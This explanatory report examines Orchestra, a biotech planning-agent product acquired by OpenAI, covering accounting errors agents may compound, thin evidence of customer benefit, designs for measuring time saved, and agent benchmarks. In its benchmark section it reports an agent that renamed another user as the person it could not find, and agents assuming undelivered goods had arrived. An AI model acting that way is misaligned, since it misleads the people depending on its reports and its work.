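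An agent can also count a cost twice. In the CRO example, if the agent records the missing $0.3 million invoice when it arrives but doesn't remove the accrual, the quarter's work appears to have cost $1.3 million instead of $1.0 million. If the agent then uses this figure to forecast the next quarter, the forecast will also be too high.

If an agent has a 90% chance of closing each month's books without adding a lasting error, and the months are independent, the chance that the books are still right after a year is 0.9¹², or 28%. If the finance team checks the books against the CRO's records each quarter and corrects any errors, the chance that they are right never falls below 0.9³, or 73%.

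A biotech could test an agent by having it estimate accruals from past documents, then comparing them with what the CRO later billed for the same work. The company should run the months in sequence and let the agent carry forward its own balances, since correcting them every month would hide the errors that build up. The invoices won't show whether the agent judged progress correctly, so the company would also have to compare the agent's EV figures with the trial's records of patient visits.

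## Who used the software and how well it worked

Orchestra does not seem to have publicly named a customer or published a testimonial or case study. In its October 2025 job advertisement, it wrote only that its customers worked on neurodegeneration, cancer, metabolic disease and biomanufacturing. The job directory Hotfix also mentions cancer and neurodegeneration, but it may have copied this from the company. These customers probably had very different needs, since a biomanufacturing company might want to plan production runs and have no clinical trials.

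Simplify repeats a claim from another website, VentureCapitalTracker, that Orchestra had pilots and "dozens of biotech design partners" before the product's general release. A design partner tries an unfinished product and tells the developer what to change, often without paying. "Dozens" implies at least 24 partners, and Orchestra employed only 10 to 20 people at its public debut, so most partners can't have had much of its staff's time. Some may have tested the earlier software for sharing projects between companies, which Simplify's page mainly describes. It is unclear how many pilots led to a purchase.

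Nobody seems to have reported that Moderna or Novo Nordisk, which Mills names as partners of OpenAI, used Orchestra.

### Which employees used it

| Employee | What the software was for | Who described it |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists | Managing their studies every day and coordinating with their teams | Orchestra's advertisement |
| Scientists | Handing agents the monitoring of studies, timelines and likely delays | Mills |
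| Program managers | Seeing how their work connects to the company's goals | Orchestra's advertisement |
| Executives | Seeing the same connections and sharing a roadmap with scientific teams | Orchestra's advertisement and API Evangelist |

Orchestra's descriptions list the software's intended users but don't show how many of them used it. The list leaves out finance staff, although they would have the most use for the variance analysis that Orchestra promoted in its b2match entry.

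Mills describes scientists delegating the tracking of timelines, but in the team Tzianabos describes, that is the program manager's job. In a biotech with 15 employees, one person may well do both jobs. A scientist who also manages a program has more to gain from an agent than a full-time program manager does, but less time to check its work.

### What the company and its buyer claimed

Orchestra said it automated "weeks of manual effort," which is the closest thing to a claimed result, but this describes the work before automation. To work out how much time a customer saved, a reader would also need to know how long the work took afterward, including the time people spent checking the agent's output.

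OpenAI wrote under the headline of its announcement that the platform "accelerates progress toward new treatments". No one seems to have published a measurement to support this, or any figures for hours saved, delays avoided or mistakes made. Orchestra doesn't seem to have published its revenue or renewal rate either. A high renewal rate would at least show that customers thought the software was worth paying for.

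Orchestra had been out of stealth for only 14 months when OpenAI bought it, so no customer could yet have shown that the software brought a drug to market sooner. But a few months would have been enough to measure whether program managers spent less time on updates.

### A comparison that would measure the benefit

Comparing a company's performance before and after it bought the software would be misleading. Companies tend to buy planning software after a bad year, and the next year would probably be better even without it. A company may also have hired a new program manager at the same time.

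A researcher could instead find 20 biotechs that agree to adopt the software over a year, randomize the order in which they start, and compare the companies that have started with those still waiting. The vendor would lose no customers, since every company would get the software in the end.

The researcher should time the work, not just ask people how much time they saved. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 programming tasks. The 16 developers took 19% longer with AI but believed afterward that it had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown is out of date because the tools have improved a lot, but people may still misjudge how much time they save.

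How many observations the study needs depends on how much a measure normally varies and how small an improvement the researcher wants to detect. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

- observations per group ≈ 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ difference to detect)²

With invented but plausible values, this gives:

| Measure | Standard deviation | Improvement to detect | Needed in each group |
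|---|---|---|---|
| Hours a manager spends on updates and reports each week | 6 hours | 4 hours | 36 managers |
| Time from an event, such as a failed batch, to the change in the plan | 8 days | 6 days | 28 events |
| How late a milestone is | 10 weeks | 2 weeks | 392 milestones |

The study could measure the first two within a year, especially if it compared each manager's hours before and after adoption, which would reduce the number of managers needed. Late milestones are much harder to measure. If each of the 20 biotechs reaches ten milestones a year, collecting 784 of them would take almost four years, and the study would need even longer because milestones in the same program tend to be late together. A vendor with a year of data and a few dozen customers could therefore make credible claims about hours, but probably not about delays.

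The proposed test on a finished program, described earlier, would be cheaper than a study of live programs and would show whether an agent notices problems, but only a live study could show whether anyone acts on its warnings.

### Tests of agents on other professional work

The closest evidence on how well such agents perform comes from tests on other kinds of office work. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) covers 44 occupations, including project management specialists. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons in September 2025, and OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December. But the models were given the files they needed and produced one piece of work per task, while a program manager often has to find out that a document exists and then persuade someone to send it.

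*TheAgentCompany* (2024), led by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, comes closer to this side of the job. It gave agents 175 tasks in a simulated software company with a chat system, shared files and colleagues played by language models. In a 2025 update, the best agent fully completed about 30% of the tasks and did somewhat better on project management. One agent couldn't find the right person to ask, so it gave another user that person's name. The equivalent in a drug program would be accepting an answer about the batch from whoever at the CDMO replied first.

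Program management also goes on for years, and few tests last long enough to capture that. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had agents run a simulated vending-machine business, ordering stock by email and waiting for it to arrive. Some models made good profits on average, but every model had runs that failed badly. Agents forgot orders or assumed goods had arrived when they hadn't, and they rarely recovered.

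The models in these last two tests are old, and current ones would do far better. The tests are more useful for showing which situations a company should try before trusting an agent, such as an unanswered question or a shipment still at customs. Orchestra's software could also prevent some of these failures by keeping orders and dates in a plan outside the model's memory. In the more recent accounting tests described earlier, the best agents still rarely got everything right every time.

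Language models also tend to rate their own output more highly than that of others. An agent comparing its forecast of a delivery date with an experienced manufacturing lead's may wrongly favor its own. A company should therefore let the lead settle such disagreements, or keep a record of which forecasts turn out to be right.

### The case for faster coordination

Much of the work that disconnected systems create is repetitive, like copying the delivery date from place to place in the invented week. An agent that copies the date correctly saves time, and the task requires little knowledge of drugs.

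McKinsey's *Boosting biopharma R&D performance with a next-generation technology stack* reports that drug companies already use generative AI to write clinical study reports and submit applications "in record times", and that automating trial startup can shorten trials. It also describes models that help companies decide when to open "rescue sites". These are much like the backup sites in the enrollment example, where most of the benefit came from acting early. McKinsey advises companies on buying such technology, so it has a reason to be optimistic.

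The speed of COVID-19 vaccine development is stronger evidence that the usual timetable isn't fixed by biology. Pfizer and BioNTech got emergency authorization in the United States less than a year after starting the project. They overlapped stages that companies normally run one after another, and made doses before they knew whether the vaccine worked.

But better information about dates was only a small part of this. Governments had agreed to buy the doses, volunteers were plentiful, and infections were so common that the trial had a result within months. The companies could also build on years of earlier research. An ordinary biotech with $6 million in the bank can't get these advantages from software. But if it did overlap more stages, it would need an accurate plan more than before, because a change in one stage would affect work already under way in the next.

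### What coordination can't shorten

If patients have to take a drug for a year, an agent can't get the result in six months. A rare disease may have few patients to enroll, and tracking the FDA's review of an application more closely doesn't speed it up.

Some of the waiting is also deliberate. A company that prepares for Phase III before it has the Phase II results saves time if the drug works. But by Citeline's figures, only about 28% of drugs pass Phase II, so the company would waste that preparation about 72% of the time. A board may be sensible to wait, even though the wait looks like poor coordination on a chart.

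According to Bain & Company's *How to Break Through Pharma's Innovation Bottleneck with AI*, trials take over a third longer than they did a decade ago, and more than half of sites say they are short of capacity. Bain, which like McKinsey sells advice to drug companies, calls for radical changes in how companies design, run and govern trials. Better coordination would help with running trials, but it would not fix a protocol that requires too many scans, and using agents at the drug company would not add nurses at hospitals.

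Agents could even make the shortage worse, because they make it so cheap to send a message. Suppose a trial coordinator at a hospital is busy 90% of the time and each request takes an hour on average. In a simple queueing model with random arrivals and varying task lengths:

- average wait = hours per request × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)

A new request waits 9 working hours (0.9 ÷ 0.1). If sponsors' agents add 5% more requests, the coordinator is busy 94.5% of the time and the wait rises to about 17 hours. A drug company should probably limit how often its agents may contact sites, and have them look for the answer in existing records first.

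### How many months are at stake

No published study seems to separate the part of a program's length that poor coordination causes. An invented breakdown of a ten-year clinical program shows how the argument depends on it:

| Part of the program | Months | Most that better coordination could save | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating and following patients | 36 | 0 | The length of treatment |
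| Enrolling patients | 36 | 3 | Finding patients who qualify |
| Gaps between trials | 24 | 6 | Decisions, fundraising and making the drug |
| Preparing trials and analyzing results | 14 | 3 | Ethics reviews and checking data |
| FDA review | 10 | 0 | The FDA's own work |
| Total | 120 | 12 | |

Perfect coordination would shorten this program by a year, or 10%. If agents achieved half of that, they would save six months. The estimate depends most on the gaps between trials, where the evidence is weakest. If half of the time between trials were avoidable instead of a quarter, the maximum saving would rise from 12 to 18 months. O'Dwyer's explanation for the gaps supports a high estimate, but it includes late decisions, which an agent can't make for the board.

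Saving even a few months can be worth a great deal for a drug that succeeds. For the many drugs that fail, good coordination mainly helps companies find out sooner. The biotech in the spending example planned to spend $0.6 million a month, so if it learned four months earlier that its drug had failed and stopped the program, it could save up to $2.4 million for its next one.
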